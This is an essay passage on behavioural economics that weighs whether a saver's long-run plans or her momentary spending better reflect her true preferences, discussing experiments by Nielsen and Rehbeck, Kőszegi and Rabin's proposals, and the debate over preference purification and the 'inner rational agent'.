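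Špecián examines two attempts to identify which choices show what people truly want. In 2008 Beshears and other economists gave reasons to distrust a choice if it is complex, involves outcomes at different dates, follows a default, or comes from someone who has little experience or has been exposed to marketing. In 2015 Allcott and Sunstein recommended relying on informed, considered and active choices, and on long-run choices if people are present-biased. Špecián objects that such criteria are vague, since any cut-off for "enough" experience would be arbitrary.

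They also give little support to the saver's plan. Her plan and her spending both involve different dates, and she knows as little about old age when she makes the plan as when she breaks it. The only basis for choosing between them is the rule in favour of long-run choices, and applying that rule assumes that the plan speaks for her. Špecián calls the rule a value judgement and adds that people who report long-run preferences may be describing what they think they ought to want.

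This worry applies to the saving surveys. Few of the employees in Choi and colleagues' survey who planned to save more soon had done so four months later. As with the birth plan, either the plan or the later inaction could fail to reflect the person's goals, and some employees may just have given the respectable answer. Beshears and colleagues' study of one company gives somewhat better evidence that the plans reflect employees' goals. Employees without a deadline took longer to join but eventually reached the same participation rate as those with one, although nobody made them join. If staying out had suited their goals, it is less clear why so many joined, though some may have had a pay rise in the meantime.

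Ostapiuk defends the calm choice on other grounds. Drawing on Holton, he argues that people's intentions show what they really want, and that acting on them supports autonomy in a way that acting on a passing desire does not. If he is right, plans would have some authority even if they brought no more pleasure. But the woman who misjudged the pain also formed an intention, and she would have formed a different one if she had known what she was choosing.

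Kőszegi and Rabin recommend looking for circumstances in which people are unlikely to err. A hungry person, for example, knows how valuable food is on an empty stomach. They add that people may judge impulsive purchases better when they don't feel the impulse. An observer therefore has to know which kind of error is involved before deciding when to trust someone's choice.

Kőszegi and Rabin also suggest a way to compare what someone needs in different states. Suppose a host wants to know whether a guest would benefit more from a main course when she is not very hungry or from a starter when she is very hungry. Her own answer is unreliable, because she judges both by her present hunger. But he could ask her in each state how much of some unrelated good she would give up for the food, and compare the two amounts. The good must be worth the same to her in both states, and Kőszegi and Rabin suggest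 retirement savings. This doesn't work for the saver, because we are trying to find out how much she values retirement savings. The method also assumes that a person's preferences are consistent over time.

Experience could also matter in experiments on work. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) describes how people may overestimate how much they will work if they are most tired when they make the final decision. Their earlier commitment to work hard may then be the mistake, and doing less may be an improvement. Projection bias magnifies any existing present bias, more so when people are tired, though it does not favour the present by itself. Tired people could therefore seem more impatient than rested people with the same preferences. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping tiredness constant. Augenblick and Rabin did so, which makes projection bias unlikely to explain their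 results.

The economist Thomas Schelling raised a doubt about judging a choice by how people feel afterwards. In a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and his crew hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump to treat the wound. He begs them not to, but later seems glad to be alive. According to Ostapiuk, Schelling at first found the case easy, since a short time in pain had saved a life. Then he noticed that Ahab would be grateful only once he felt no pain and expected none. Schelling did not think that even a request from Ahab beforehand would settle whether the operation was best for him. Counting the moments at which Ahab approves would not help, because an hour of agony always contains fewer moments than the rest of his life.

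### When someone points out the conflict

Another test is to show people their conflicting choices together and see which ones they keep. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried this for choices about risk with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw six principles of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are available. For each principle, participants decided whether to let a rule based on it choose lotteries for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose from 33 sets of lotteries, which the experimenters selected to provoke violations. For instance, someone might violate independence by picking a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 20 per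 cent chance of $7 and a 40 per cent chance of $6, but switching to the $6 lottery when the $7 lottery was removed.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of their decisions in the experiment could determine their pay. To check whether people would accept any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that prescribed the opposite of each principle. Participants accepted the principles about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 per cent. But those who accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who didn't.

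| Response to the conflict | Principles (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 per cent as cases in which people made a mistake by their own standards. They trust the revised choices more because participants knew more when making them.

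Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people is less encouraging. It tested only the independence principle, which says that someone's preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Participants who had accepted the principle and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, the same rate as for the opposite rule. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the principle in 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is hard to interpret, but it gives a reason to doubt that people who change their choices have always thought harder about them.

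Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many violations did not count for more than others. Participants corrected their choices significantly more often to fit a principle than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then tested irrelevant alternatives online with 451 new participants. Those who had accepted the principle and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The laboratory figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Pointing out a conflict therefore moves some people towards this principle, but most violations in the online study remained. About half the online participants had also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules.

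It is hard to know what to conclude when someone keeps a choice that breaks her own rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated principle even after an explanation. However, experiments going back to 1974 found that people continued to break the independence principle after reading arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) considers whether such people break it intentionally and regard their choices as rational. If so, the principle may be the wrong standard for them.

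### The same test for choices over time

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest applying their method to principles about time, and ask whether a financial adviser could improve someone's saving by enforcing a constant discount rate. One such principle, time stationarity, requires someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow to prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31. A researcher could test it in a single sitting. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.7 accepts the principle, then sees that she has broken it by choosing the $100 today and the $110 in 31 days. If she switches to the $110 tomorrow, her impatience about today was probably a mistake by her own standards. If she switches to the $100 in 30 days, the mistake was probably her patience about next month.

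Dynamic consistency, which requires the woman to carry out a plan if only the date has changed, is harder to test because the result depends on when the researcher points out the conflict. If he does so today, she still prefers the $110 and sides with her plan, but on the thirtieth day she prefers the $100 and drops it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's study did not have this problem, because waiting between the lottery choices and the review did not make any lottery more tempting. The test would be most informative if the woman took the $110 on the thirtieth day after seeing both choices, because she would then be overruling a preference she still felt.

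Evidence from Malawi suggests that how soon a payment is due does affect how people revise their plans. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues let people in rural areas revise earlier decisions about when they would receive money. The experimenters randomly assigned how close the first possible payment was, and people were more likely to move money towards the present when it was close. People who had shown present bias in an earlier survey were also more likely to do so. This is evidence that some participants had self-control problems, but not that their earlier decisions were better for them. People may also revise a plan because relatives expect a share of the money or because the original plan was a mistake.

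Wei and Hsee's ten-second prompt was a better test of reflection, because it moved people towards their stated aim whether they had been too indulgent or too prudent. But the experimenters had set that aim, which was the most happiness over both phases, and everything happened within a few minutes. No one has told the saver how to weigh tonight against her old age.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

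These tests look for the preferences that someone would have if she made no mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this approach. They say that economists often respond to evidence of unstable preferences by treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

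Suppose we correct the saver's errors, so that she knows what her pension will pay, calculates correctly, predicts her own behaviour and overlooks nothing relevant. She still has to decide how much a dinner tonight is worth compared with comfort at seventy. Her preferences may really vary with the date, and correcting her errors might not change them. An economist who is sure that her β would now be 1 assumes that her preferences were consistent all along and that her errors hid them.

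The best reply is that purification doesn't require an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (an "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory) distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On a structural account, coherence is a standard for assessing her preferences, much as grammar is a standard for assessing her sentences. We can apply either standard without supposing that she has an inner self who meets it perfectly.

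This answers the complaint about psychology. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their lottery choices to fit a principle they had accepted, they made their own attitudes more coherent, and we can say so without assuming an inner agent. We also don't need to assume one when the error is a false belief, such as a gambler's belief that tails is due. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

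The structural account is less helpful with the saver, because she can make her attitudes coherent in more than one way. She can keep her plan and give up the dinners, or keep the dinners and stop regarding them as lapses. To choose between these, we would need to know which of her attitudes matters more to her, and her answer may change over time, for example between payday and later in the month.

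### If neither choice has priority

If no test can show whether the plan or the spending better expresses the saver's goals, her friends cannot say that she pursues a long-run goal badly, because that gives priority to her plan. Nobody can say that spending serves her goals either, because that gives priority to what she wants on payday. We can say only that she wants different things at different times.

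Some criticisms of the agent would still hold whichever choice has priority. If she predicts that she will save and then spends the money, her prediction is false. If a trader exploits her changing preferences, she ends up worse off by the standards she has at each trade. A woman who misjudged the pain of labour also made a clear mistake, because she would have wanted the anaesthetic from the start if she had known how painful it would be.

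It would be harder to know how to help her. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that a policy designed for people who make one kind of mistake may do more harm than good to people who make another. Binding birth plans, for example, would hurt women who had misjudged the pain. Špecián concludes that policymakers should be humble about steering people towards their supposed true preferences.

An employer who wants to leave the decision to his employees cannot be completely neutral. If he asks them in January how much of their March pay they want to save, he favours the preferences they have when they plan, whereas asking on payday favours the ones they have when the money arrives. He could ask in January and let them change their answers in March, but then their March preferences would always decide the amount.
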